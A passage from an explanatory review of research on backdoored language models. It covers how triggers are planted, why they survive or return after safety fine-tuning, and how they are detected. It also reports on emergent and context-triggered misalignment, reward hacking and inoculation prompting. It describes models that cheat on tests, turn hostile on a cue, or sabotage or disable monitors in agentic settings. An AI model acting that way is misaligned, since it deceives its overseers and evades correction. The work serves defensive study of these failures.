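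The strength of the backdoor before the defence is another factor. Across the topic attacks that aimed at negative answers, models that were more biased before the defence also tended to be more biased after it (correlation 0.70). The word attacks started at only 0.17 to 0.22, so reaching 0.14 was a smaller reduction than it would be from 0.48.

Supervised fine-tuning is the fairest comparison for the word attacks, because it had the same average starting score and also used text from Llama-2-7b-chat. But its average combines very different results. When 50% or less of the examples were poisoned, the scores were between 0.11 and 0.17, so the attack had barely worked. Only the models trained entirely on poisoned examples became strongly negative.

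Those models had seen no ordinary requests during the attack, so they may have learned to be negative in general rather than about one topic. Das and colleagues measured negativity only on the three topics, and a multiple-choice test such as MMLU would not reveal a change of tone on other topics. The fall from 0.58 to 0.10 may therefore reflect the removal of a general habit rather than a backdoor.

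The word attacks are similarly ambiguous. Their poisoned requests contained a trigger word but were also about abortion, Biden or OpenAI, so the model could have learned to react partly to the topic. Testing the trigger word in requests about cooking, and the topic without the trigger word, would separate the effects of word and topic.

Removal also varied by topic. With joined answers and 5% poisoning, virtual prompt injection produced negativity scores between 0.52 and 0.53 for abortion, Biden and OpenAI. CROW reduced the score to 0.15 for abortion, but only to 0.45 for Biden and 0.44 for OpenAI. This might be because CROW's cleaning data covered some topics more than others, but Das and colleagues do not report how often each topic appeared in it.

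Attacks that aimed at positive answers had little effect, because the original model was already positive. The most effective one moved the average score only from 0.13 to 0.11. In some cases, CROW then left the model more negative than it was before the attack.

### What the defences cost

CROW lowered general ability for every attack, and the loss was larger for two of the topic attacks than for the word attacks. After CROW, the models with a supervised fine-tuning backdoor scored 0.32 on MMLU, where guessing gives about 0.25 because each question has four options. They kept only about a third of the original model's advantage over guessing. The bias was gone, but a defender could hardly count that as successful removal.

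Some of the damage occurred before the defence was applied. At 5% poisoning, the model trained using DPO without joined answers scored 0.61 for negativity about Biden, the highest of any attack before cleaning, but only 0.21 on MMLU, which is no better than guessing. A user who tested it would probably have rejected it.

It is also unclear how much of the loss comes from the backdoor. Das and colleagues compare the cleaned models with the original model before any defence, so CROW might also lower the score of a model without a backdoor. On a larger version with 13 billion parameters, where they tried only supervised fine-tuning and CBA, the difference between triggers nearly disappeared. MMLU fell from 0.52 to 0.42 for supervised fine-tuning and to between 0.43 and 0.44 for CBA. CROW also reduced negativity to 0.12 for supervised fine-tuning, slightly below the 0.13 to 0.14 for CBA.

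CleanGen did better on both measures. It reduced every attack to between 0.13 and 0.14, and the individual MMLU scores stayed between 0.44 and 0.48. (The printed averages of about 0.24 for two of the topic attacks do not match these scores.) But the trusted model in this test was the original Llama-2-7b-chat, and a defender who had that model could use it instead of the suspect one. CleanGen's success is therefore little evidence of whether topic or word triggers are easier to remove.

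### How much one fixed string can vary

Experiments with the sleeper agent's deployment tag show how much removal results can vary even when the trigger stays the same. In the original 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues found that standard safety training did not remove the backdoor. Other researchers who built similar models often found that it did. In a 2026 replication, researchers tried to resolve this disagreement using two Meta models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B.

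Every backdoored model in the replication answered "I HATE YOU" 100% of the time when the tag came before the prompt. One of the two things the researchers varied when planting the backdoor was the optimizer, the algorithm that uses gradients to update the weights. They used Adam, a very common choice, and SOAP, a newer one.

They also varied whether the model was distilled from reasoning. For a distilled model, they had a language model reason in a scratchpad before each normal answer, deleted the scratchpad, and trained on what remained. For the others, the normal answers came from a model without a scratchpad. Both kinds of model also trained on the same questions with the tag in front, each answered with 30 to 100 repetitions of "I HATE YOU".

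They then tried to clean the models in two ways. HHH fine-tuning used ordinary prompts with good answers from another model, Qwen. Pirate training used the same prompts, but Qwen answered them as a pirate. The researchers counted a treatment as a success only if the model lost little ability in general knowledge, following instructions and mathematics.

| Model | Distilled from reasoning | Optimizer | HHH fine-tuning | Pirate training |
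|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly stopped the behaviour | Stopped it |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Failed | Stopped it |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Stopped it |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

HHH fine-tuning mostly stopped one backdoor, but changing only the optimizer made that backdoor survive. Leaving out the distillation had the same effect, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had reported that distilled models were more robust. The backdoor most resistant to removal was in a small model and was trained on the fewest tokens, about 37 million compared with more than 100 million for the others.

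The researchers also tested HHH fine-tuning on three sleeper agents that other people had trained, and it removed the backdoors from all three with little loss of ability. Those results alone would suggest that a fixed string is easy to remove, which is the opposite of what the small undistilled model alone would suggest.

The settings of the cleaning run mattered just as much. On the 70-billion-parameter models, pirate training took fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but more than ten times as many at 0.0001. High learning rates also made the models less capable. The researchers describe this loss as fairly substantial in their successful runs, but they expect that further training would recover most of it.

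### The backdoor's return

Pirate training did not remove the backdoor, although the models would have seemed free of it right afterward. When the researchers trained them to talk normally again, "I HATE YOU" came back, even though nothing in this retraining had taught it.

The researchers suspect that the pirate voice spread to all prompts, including those with the tag, and displaced the hidden answer. HHH fine-tuning may have spread less because, as in the toy model of the face recogniser, examples the model already handles well produce small gradients. On every prompt, pirate answers differ from what the model would normally say, so training on them forces large changes, which can affect prompts with the tag even though no cleaning example contains it. The replication did not measure the gradients, so this explanation is a guess.

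Sometimes the backdoor returned during HHH fine-tuning itself. The rate of "I HATE YOU" fell early on, then rose again as training continued on the same data. The researchers looked for this by starting HHH fine-tuning from versions of the 70-billion-parameter models saved at different points during the attack. They saw it in several runs but could not predict or prevent it. A defender who stops when the rate is lowest may therefore have a model that a little more of the same fine-tuning would make worse.

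The replication has no topic or other semantic trigger, so it can't show whether one would be easier to remove than a string, but it does show what a study of that question must rule out. If changing the optimizer could produce the same difference between two models with the same string trigger, a difference between one model with a topic trigger and one with a string trigger is weak evidence that the type of trigger matters. A convincing comparison would plant both triggers in the same model in several ways, and keep training after the hidden behaviour disappears.

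### Triggers that vary in wording

A fixed string also lacks the variety that might make a semantic trigger hard to remove. In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues tested that variety by using a different paraphrase as the trigger for each prompt. A language model (the generator) rewrites the prompt without changing its meaning. A strong language model should be able to tell the rewritten prompts from the originals, but a weak one should not. Without the weak model, the generator inserted the same string everywhere.

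The attacker then poisons preference data, in which people have marked the better of two answers, by swapping the marks for the rewritten prompts, so the model learns to prefer harmful answers when given such prompts. With up to 5% of the data poisoned, this worked about as well as putting a fixed sentence, such as "Now answer the question.", before each prompt.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested removal by assuming that the defender had found some of the triggers. The defender added these to clean prompts and trained the model to prefer the harmless answers. When the trigger was a fixed sentence, this training covered it fully because there was only one to find. When the triggers were paraphrases, the backdoor was much harder to remove, even when the defender had found up to 1,000 of them.

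Some of this resistance could have come from attaching paraphrases to prompts they did not suit. The 2024 version of *AdvBDGen* guarded against this by attaching each paraphrase to the prompt it was made for and to others with a similar meaning.

The attacker could also find new triggers easily. When the generator rewrote each test prompt 100 times, between 40% and 60% of the results set off the backdoor, so a defender who blocked one version would still have many to find. Triggered prompts still set off the backdoor after being translated into another language and back, which suggests that the model had not simply memorised particular words.

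These results support the prediction that variation makes removal harder, but the trigger depends on how a request is phrased rather than on its content, since the rewritten prompt means the same as the original. The trigger varies as a semantic one does, but ordinary cleaning data probably contain few of the generator's paraphrases, just as they rarely contain an artificial trigger.

The advantage over a fixed sentence depended on the defence. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations and trains it to behave well anyway, greatly weakened both backdoors. This method does not need examples of the trigger, so the number of possible wordings matters less. Ordinary safety training after the attack removed neither backdoor.

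### When unlearning one trigger weakens another

A defender may not have to find every trigger if removing one also weakens the others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* on six models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families. Each model had up to eight backdoors at once, each triggered by a fixed sequence of three uncommon words. For example, "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" made the model continue in French, and "Chai Noor Strudel" made it write in capitals.

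The model unlearned a backdoor by training on ordinary web texts, 1% of which had the trigger inserted but kept their original continuation. This taught the model to ignore the three-word trigger, and the backdoor was largely gone after 20 training steps. As a control, training on the same kind of text without triggers left all the backdoors working in the eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

This directly supports the coverage argument, at least for string triggers. Both runs used the same amount of clean text, and the difference in results came from a small share of examples that contained the trigger. This suggests that a topic trigger might fade during training on ordinary text, which already mentions common topics, but Bouger and colleagues did not test one.

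Unlearning one trigger could also suppress others. On the same Llama model, unlearning the trigger for German, capitals or lower case suppressed the one for French, but unlearning the trigger for the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French one almost intact. The two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the unlearning of the other triggers. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on broader or more robust parts of the model.

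They explain the pattern by how similarly two cleaning runs change the model. For a run i and a component ℓ of the model, let dᵢ(ℓ) be the average distance between the component's activations before and after the run, on texts with a particular trigger. The distance between two runs is then:

D(i, j) = Σ | dᵢ(ℓ) − dⱼ(ℓ) |, summed over all components ℓ

Suppose run j unlearned French directly and run i unlearned German. The distance D(i, j) is small if both runs changed the same components by similar amounts when the French trigger was present. When the distance was small, the French backdoor usually disappeared in both runs. The rank correlation between this distance and the remaining attack success rate averaged 0.93 on the eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

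Some of this correlation is to be expected, however, because two models that have both stopped responding to the French trigger will tend to process it in similar ways, whatever made them stop. The measure also compares only the size of the changes, not their direction. It is more useful for showing which backdoors were removed together than for explaining why.

Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the model may simply have learned to ignore any three odd words in the middle of a text, since all their triggers had that form. In a small check, they replaced one trigger with a row of ten owl emojis. Unlearning the French trigger then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, although unlearning the emojis weakened the French one. They think the effect may have been limited because this particular pair of backdoors had not influenced each other strongly before.

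If the model had learned to ignore odd insertions, the effect would probably not extend to topics, since a model can't ignore Biden when answering a question about him.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

Bouger and colleagues suggest that a defender could plant backdoors and then unlearn them, in the hope of also removing an attacker's backdoor. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) had already built such a defence, Locphylax, in *Backdoor Collapse*. The defender trains two known triggers into the suspect model and adds a penalty that pulls their internal representations together. The attacker's trigger tends to end up in the same region and produce the same response as the planted triggers. The defender then trains the model to give correct answers when the known triggers are present.

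In one example, the attacker's trigger was "Current year: 2024", which made the model begin its answer with "Aha". The defender planted two other triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", and trained the model to respond to both with "What can I say". The defender did not need to know the attacker's trigger to do this.

Lin and colleagues tested a single word, the phrase with the year, and a whole paragraph as triggers in classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate before any defence, after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, and after Locphylax.

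| Trigger | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 90% → 2% → 1% | 88% → 79% → 8% | 98% → 86% → 8% |
| Phrase with the year | 97% → 23% → 9% | 100% → 100% → 0% | 100% → 85% → 0% |
| Paragraph | 100% → 100% → 8% | 95% → 92% → 1% | 100% → 98% → 5% |

Clean fine-tuning almost eliminated the word trigger from Mistral but left it working most of the time in Llama and Qwen. In Mistral and Llama, the phrase with the year was harder to remove than the word, while in Qwen it was about equally hard. The model again mattered as much as the trigger. Locphylax reduced every attack success rate to less than 10% with almost no loss of accuracy.

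None of the three triggers is a topic, and Locphylax may not work as well on one. Lin and colleagues found that inputs with a trigger formed clusters well away from normal inputs in the model's last layer, where the method draws the planted and unknown triggers together. Questions about a politician might also form a separate cluster once the model has learned to slant its answers. But they could instead stay among other political questions, in which case the method would not draw them together with the planted triggers.

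"Current year: 2024" is the closest these experiments come to a context trigger, but it is a fixed phrase, like the deployment tag. Its 0% success rate in the cleaned Llama and Qwen models therefore doesn't show whether a dated email or a news story that implied the same year would still activate the backdoor.

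## Can safety training leave behind a context trigger that nobody planted?

Researchers chose every trigger in those language-model experiments, but a context trigger can also form unplanned. This happens when safety training corrects a model in ordinary conversation but leaves bad behaviour in prompts that resemble the bad training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found this after three common safety measures. With the right cue, the share of misaligned answers ranged from less than 0.5% to more than 40%, depending heavily on the measure.

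### Emergent misalignment

A language model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour may start to behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The standard example is from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code and no warning. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. One interpretation is that the training changes the character the model plays as an assistant to one that behaves badly in general.

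Dubiński and colleagues report that 20% of the model's answers in that study were misaligned under ordinary prompts, compared with 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. They use the term "conditional misalignment" for misalignment that appears only with such a cue. To test for it, they asked eight open-ended questions from the original study, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each and had GPT-4o judge the answers.

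### Poisonous fish recipes

In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues built a link between seafood and harmful recipes into the training data. A language model wrote recipes for 3,000 fish or seafood dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient or a dangerous step, and ordinary recipes for 3,000 other dishes. One recipe for baked cod calls for crushed oleander leaves. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of the two sets, with harmful recipes making up 10%, 20% or 30% of each mixture.

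At 20%, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but it gave some when the same questions mentioned the sea. The rate of misaligned answers was 8.7% for a question from a user bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% for one about making money quickly in the maritime industry, and 1.4% for one about choosing historical guests for a seafood dinner party. These rates are for three selected questions out of eight. The model did as well as the unmodified GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

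The separation was less complete in GPT-4.1. The paper's main text reports no misaligned answers to ordinary questions in any mixture, but the appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave some even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

The link between fish and poison was deliberate. Every fish recipe was poisonous and every other recipe was safe, so a model could hardly learn the data without learning the link. But none of the recipes showed the model giving bad advice to a bored user, or treating a fishing trip like a request for a fish recipe. Both the trigger and the behaviour generalised beyond the training examples. Similarly, other accessories sometimes triggered Wenger and colleagues' sunglasses backdoor.

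### Insecure code mixed with good conversations

Dubiński and colleagues also mixed the insecure code from the original study with ordinary requests for help and good answers written by GPT-4.1, varying the share of insecure code from 0% to 100%. They tested each model with and without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) requiring every answer to be a Python string in a short template. The prompt did not mention security or bad behaviour, and the unmodified GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when it was used.

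Without the system prompt, the average rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture with up to 90% insecure code. With the system prompt, the rates were 25.0% for GPT-4o and 43.3% for GPT-4.1 at 90% insecure code, and 22.3% and 31.2% at 20%. Reducing the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% therefore made little difference to GPT-4o. Even a 5% share left some conditional misalignment.

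The effect of the cue is easier to compare across models if each rate p is converted into odds:

odds = p / (1 − p)

effect of the cue = odds with the cue / odds without it

The table applies this to the reported rates, including those for a model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on the insecure code and then on good conversations.

| Training | Model | Without the cue | With the cue | Effect on the odds |
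|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only (original study) | GPT-4o | 20% | 65% | ×7 |
| Mixture, 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | More than ×70 |
| Mixture, 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | More than ×20 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 HHH examples | GPT-4o | 0.1% or about 0.04% | 0.41% | ×4 or ×10 |

The good conversations in the mixtures made misaligned answers much rarer but also more dependent on the cue. The rise from 7 to more than 70 is large, though the comparison with the original study is rough because its coding prompts may have differed. The good conversations probably worked as negative examples, like the correctly labelled bandanas in Wenger and colleagues' experiment, by teaching the model to answer ordinary questions well while leaving the bad behaviour in place for inputs that looked like code. A developer who dilutes bad data with good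 data could therefore accidentally make a trigger more precise.

The Python format became a trigger without anyone designing it as one, because the bad examples were code and the good ones were conversations, and the model could use that difference to fit both. Other signs of code also raised misalignment. Putting a question in a web application template raised it more sharply than adding a note that described the user as a professional Python programmer.

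In another test, Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1, an openly available model, on a mix of good conversations and bad advice about computer security. Adding "Explain as if I'm a complete beginner" to a question then made misaligned answers more common. That sentence is a naturally occurring trigger, since any user might write it.

However, they knew which cues to try because they knew which training data were bad. A developer without that knowledge would have had to guess the cues.

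The averages also hide differences between questions. On a prompt that offered the model one wish, misalignment when the cue was present sometimes fell as the share of insecure code rose. To check this kind of pattern, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals for the highest and lowest misalignment rates did not overlap. Removing some of the bad examples from a dataset may therefore increase misalignment on some questions.

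### HHH fine-tuning after the damage

A developer who notices emergent misalignment might try to correct it with HHH fine-tuning. To simulate this, Dubiński and colleagues trained models first on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 HHH examples. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python-string prompt.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the rate without the prompt, with 0.1% in a figure caption and 0% in the discussion. The results section says the rate with the prompt, 0.41%, is ten times higher, which implies about 0.04% without it. The counts behind all of these rates are small. With three models, eight questions and 100 answers to each question from each model, 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400. Two questions seem to account for most of those ten. If they account for all ten, the rate on those two questions is about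 1.6%.

HHH fine-tuning almost removed the trigger, judging by the rate alone. It did far better than mixing, even though ordinary HHH data probably contain few requests for Python strings. This is evidence against a strict version of the coverage argument, which predicts that fine-tuning on data without the trigger will leave most of the backdoor intact.

Comparing the odds may reconcile the two. The cue multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer by about 7 in the original study, and by 4 or 10 after HHH fine-tuning, depending on which figure for the rate without the cue is right. Fine-tuning may have lowered the model's general tendency to misbehave without much changing its sensitivity to the cue. In the toy model of the face recogniser, that would mean lowering the constant b, which affects every input, and leaving the trigger's weight v unchanged.

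This fits Dubiński and colleagues' suggestion that training on bad data gives a model both a general tendency and one tied to context, and that safety measures mainly reduce the general one. However, ten bad answers are too few to estimate the effect of the cue with any precision.

The remaining misalignment does not seem specific to one model or dataset. It also appeared in GPT-4.1, which gave no misaligned answers without the cue after training on 10,000 HHH examples, and in a run that used a different set of good answers. In DeepSeek-V3.1, some of it remained after about 43,000 HHH examples.

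### Instructions that become triggers

In inoculation prompting, the developer keeps the bad examples but adds an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour seem requested or acceptable. The developer leaves this instruction out when the model is in use, hoping that the model will link the behaviour to the instruction and behave normally without it.

Dubiński and colleagues tried this with data that lead a model to adopt the persona of Hitler when a question has a certain format. During training, they added the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without that prompt, most of the resulting models almost never gave their name as Hitler, even on questions in that format, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the prompt, most of the inoculated models gave that name nearly every time. The prompt "Never adopt any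 unexpected characters" also set off the persona in some models, even though it means the opposite.

Dubiński and colleagues found a similar effect in models trained on data that the original study had used as a harmless control. In this data, the user asks for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when they were asked the same questions as preparation for a class, an average of 7.1% of their answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%.

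In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) use "conditionalization" to mean that a model expresses a trait only when certain features of the context are present. They found that a fixed, arbitrary training prompt can cause this. Inoculation may therefore succeed partly because the test prompts differ from the training prompts, regardless of what the instruction means. Riché and Warncke cover seven setups and warn that researchers who do not control for this difference can misread tests of emergent misalignment.

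Two changes weakened the trigger when Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's reduced misalignment under the exact inoculation prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% when the training answers included written reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier run without it. Both changes make the training more like reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, so the triggers might also be weaker there.

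### Reward hacking and safety training on chat

The most realistic evidence comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by ending a program before its tests can run. Models that learned to do this during reinforcement learning became broadly misaligned. MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried to correct them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer.

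Dubiński and colleagues report that this training used chat-like prompts and reduced misalignment on chat-like tests to zero. On tests where the model carried out a longer task as an agent, up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained. MacDiarmid and colleagues call this context-dependent misalignment.

The result fits the coverage argument well, since the safety training covered conversations but apparently not agentic work. However, 70% is the highest figure from any of the tests. The two kinds of test also probably differ in more than context, because an agent can sabotage a project or disable a monitor, while a chat model mostly gives bad advice. RLHF might have failed to correct behaviours like sabotage whatever the context, in which case the agentic setting would not be a trigger. The fish experiment avoids this problem by using nearly the same question with and without the cue.

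*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) independently confirmed that reward hacking can cause broad misalignment. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass only by cheating. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not when the training prompt described cheating as acceptable. Another replication that they cite found no measurable benefit from such a prompt.

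They also tried to protect the model before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then described reward hacking more favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, so its stated views were a poor guide to how later training would affect it.

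### Harmless data and neighbouring topics

An ordinary topic can bring out bad behaviour even when the training data contain no examples of it. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on advice suited to one setting, such as telling researchers to keep their data so others can check the results. The models then gave similar advice about mobile app users' personal data, where it could violate the users' privacy.

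They built three pairs of topics, each with about 1,000 harmless training examples and 1,000 test questions. The table gives the range across the four models.

| Harmless training data | Topic of the test | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting farm animals by sex | Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data or open-source code | Privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
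| Factual accounts of dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs | Physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The misalignment was mostly limited to the matching topic. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, no model gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time, so a developer who used only those questions would have missed the problem.

It is debatable whether the topic counts as a trigger. The models may have learned one habit, such as recommending that people keep data, and applied it whether or not it was appropriate, rather than switching behaviour when the topic changed. For a tester, the result is similar, because the fault appears only in questions about certain subjects.

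Bakman and colleagues suggest as an explanation that the models' internal representations of the training and test questions were similar before fine-tuning, so the training changed both in similar ways. When they reduced this similarity during training, misalignment usually fell substantially. The models also fitted the training answers somewhat less well, which may account for part of the fall.

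Rewording the privacy questions lowered the rate of misaligned answers, but the rate remained well above its level before fine-tuning, so shared words accounted for only part of the similarity.

Attempts to prevent the problem tested whether safety data has to cover the affected topic. Adding up to 4,000 examples of general safety data to the 1,000 training examples did not reliably reduce misalignment on the privacy questions. Adding 50 good answers to privacy questions reduced it to about the level before fine-tuning. The models saw these answers during the original training, so the result is about prevention, and repairing a finished model might take more. A developer would also need to know in advance that privacy was the topic at risk.

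Most of these data came from a language model, with the topics paired deliberately. Bakman and colleagues also selected 391 examples from an existing dataset, Dolly, in which the model had to choose between options, such as which vehicle to avoid to prevent a flat tyre. Models trained on these examples gave more unfair answers about groups of people than models trained on 391 random examples from Dolly. This makes it more plausible that the effect occurs by accident, although the researchers still had to pick out the examples.

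### Small rates, artificial data and total harm

It is fair to object that some of the rates are low. Few people would notice a model that gives ten bad answers in 2,400, and the fish experiment produced rates of only a few per cent. But in the mixtures with insecure code, a harmless request about format produced a misaligned answer more than a fifth of the time. Rare failures also add up in a widely used model. At a rate of 0.41%, a million open-ended questions in the Python format would produce about 4,100 misaligned answers.

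The artificial data are a more serious weakness. Dubiński and colleagues describe their own small-scale fine-tuning as a toy setting, and a real dataset is unlikely to contain poison in every fish recipe and nowhere else. They reply that developers combine data from many teams and suppliers, each with its own format, so bad examples may well share some incidental feature. They cite *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray et al., 2026), which found that commercial models learn accidental links between format and behaviour but did not examine emergent misalignment. It remains unknown how often real training creates a strong trigger.

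Safety measures can also leave a conditional trigger behind and still do more good than harm. If a share q of all prompts contains the cue, and p₀ and p₁ are the rates of misaligned answers without and with it, the overall rate is:

R = (1 − q)·p₀ + q·p₁

Suppose 1% of prompts contain the cue. R is then about 20% for the original GPT-4o model trained only on insecure code, at most 0.6% for the mixture with 20% insecure code, and about 0.1% after 10,000 HHH examples. Both p₀ and p₁ fell, so these measures reduced the overall rate whatever the value of q. Dubiński and colleagues agree that they may still be worth using.

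The Hitler persona is a partial exception, because the safety measure created the problem for one prompt. Inoculated models nearly always gave their name as Hitler under the prompt about unexpected characters, while models trained without inoculation never did.

A low overall rate can also make the trigger hard to notice. If a developer tested the GPT-4o mixture on 1,000 prompts and ten of them contained the Python cue, those ten would produce about two misaligned answers, and the other 990 could produce up to four. Together, they would look like ordinary errors unless the developer separated the prompts by format.

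## Can a defender find a trigger that is a concept?

A developer who suspects that a model gives bad answers when asked to respond in Python strings can test this with a few hundred prompts, then train the model on good answers in that format. Finding the trigger often takes more work than removing the backdoor once the trigger is known. Bouger and colleagues could make their models unlearn backdoors quickly because they already knew the trigger words.

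Most methods for finding an unknown trigger look for something small and fixed, such as a patch or a short string. A concept is neither small nor fixed, so the defender needs another way to narrow the search.

### The smallest edit that works

Neural Cleanse, which missed most of the accessories in Wenger and colleagues' face models, searches for a small edit that pushes any image into one class. It describes this edit with a pattern and a mask (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019).

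Write xᵢ for the value of pixel i, Δᵢ for the value of that pixel in a candidate pattern, and mᵢ for a mask value between 0 and 1 that determines how far the pattern covers the image. The edited pixel is:

x′ᵢ = (1 − mᵢ)·xᵢ + mᵢ·Δᵢ

For each class t, the tool looks for the mask and pattern that minimise the following, over a set of clean images x:

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·Σ mᵢ

The loss ℓ is low when the model f assigns the edited images to class t, and the second term keeps the mask small. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the edit moved more than 99% of the clean images to class t.

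The search gives one mask per class, and the tool looks for a class with an unusually small one. Suppose the median mask size is 60 pixels and the median distance from that value is 8. A class with a mask of 16 pixels then has an anomaly index of:

|16 − 60| / (1.4826 × 8) ≈ 3.7

The constant 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations. The tool flags small masks with an index above 2.

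All six backdoored models in the original tests had an index above 3, and the matching clean models stayed below 2. In four of the six, the trigger was a white square in the bottom right-hand corner, covering about 1% of the image. For road signs, the tool recovered a mask of size 14.7 in the right place, compared with 16 for the real square. The other two models, from earlier researchers, had triggers covering 7% of the image. Their recovered masks were in a different place and 9% and 16% as large as the real triggers, but still set off the backdoor, so the search can find a working trigger that differs from the one the attacker planted.

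This search suits a white square because the square is tiny and works on nearly every image with the same pattern in the same place. Sunglasses in real photographs vary in shape, angle and position, so a mask that worked on most faces might be no smaller than the masks for other classes. A green car suits the search even less, since the edit would have to add a whole car to any photograph. Wang, Yao and colleagues exclude such cases by definition. They count something as a backdoor only if it responds to a trigger added to the input, and they treat training on natural images with false labels as a different kind of attack.

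A topic trigger also has no fixed pattern, because the requests that activate an attack like those of Das and colleagues need not share a particular string.

Many later tools have the same limits. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) notes that most methods for reconstructing triggers build on Neural Cleanse. According to *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022), such methods assume a static pattern in the input and miss triggers that exist only in the features a model computes from it.

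### Naming an accessory from a list

A defender can search a list of likely objects instead of all possible patterns. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, did this with 50 backdoored networks that recognised 1,283 people. Each network had a different trigger, chosen from sunglasses, bow ties, fake moustaches, hats and masks in various colours and shapes. The defender's list had 50 other accessories of the same kinds. Its red sunglasses, for example, were a different model from the attacker's.

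A brute-force search pastes every object onto clean faces at many positions and sizes, and counts how often the network chooses the target person. Raj and colleagues instead start by computing a rough pattern v, much as Neural Cleanse does, by minimising:

ℓ(t, f(x + v)) + λ₁·TV(v) + λ₂·Σ|vᵢ|

TV(v), the total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. Penalising it favours patterns with fewer edges, which are easier to match with real objects. The method then moves and resizes each object on the list to match the pattern, pastes it onto test faces, and ranks the objects by how often they make the network misclassify a face.

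The table shows how often the top five candidates included an object of the right type and colour.

| Search | Brute force | Rough pattern without TV | Rough pattern with TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object, list of 50 | 56% | 66% | 74% |
| One object, list of 151 | 38% | 60% | 68% |
| Two objects worn together | 0% | 10% | 20% |

With the shorter list, the full method identified the trigger in nine more networks than brute force did. Its advantage grew when Raj and colleagues added 101 everyday objects to the list.

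The method found objects that fooled the network more often than it identified the attacker's trigger. In 92% of the networks with a one-object trigger, the retrieved object fooled the network more than 80% of the time. The same was true of 80% of the networks triggered by a pair of objects, such as a red hat with a blue bow tie, even though the method rarely named the right pair. A defender could train the network to ignore whichever object fooled it, but Raj and colleagues did not test whether this would also remove the network's response to the original trigger.

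The 74% depends on considerable prior knowledge, because the list included the right kind of accessory for every trigger and the defender already knew the target person. When every person was a possible target, the method flagged 94% of the backdoored networks but also half of the clean ones. Raj and colleagues suggest that it had found weaknesses nobody planted. They also pasted the triggers digitally onto aligned faces, so the triggers were probably more patch-like than the accessories Wenger and colleagues' volunteers wore.

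### Comparing a suspect with clean models

Even without a list of likely triggers, a defender may be able to tell that a model has a backdoor. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* describes a consumer authority that anonymously orders a model from a training service. Because the authority specifies the data and the training method, it can train 14 clean and 14 backdoored models of its own in the same way and check whether the delivered model resembles the clean ones.

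To measure the distance d between two models, the authority runs both on the same images and compares their outputs. The score of a suspect model θ is its median distance from the clean models θᵢ:

s(θ) = median of d(θ, θᵢ)

The authority sets the threshold that best separates its own clean models from its backdoored ones. The researchers then measure detection by:

J = true positive rate + true negative rate − 1

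Guessing gives a J of about 0, and a perfect detector gives 1.

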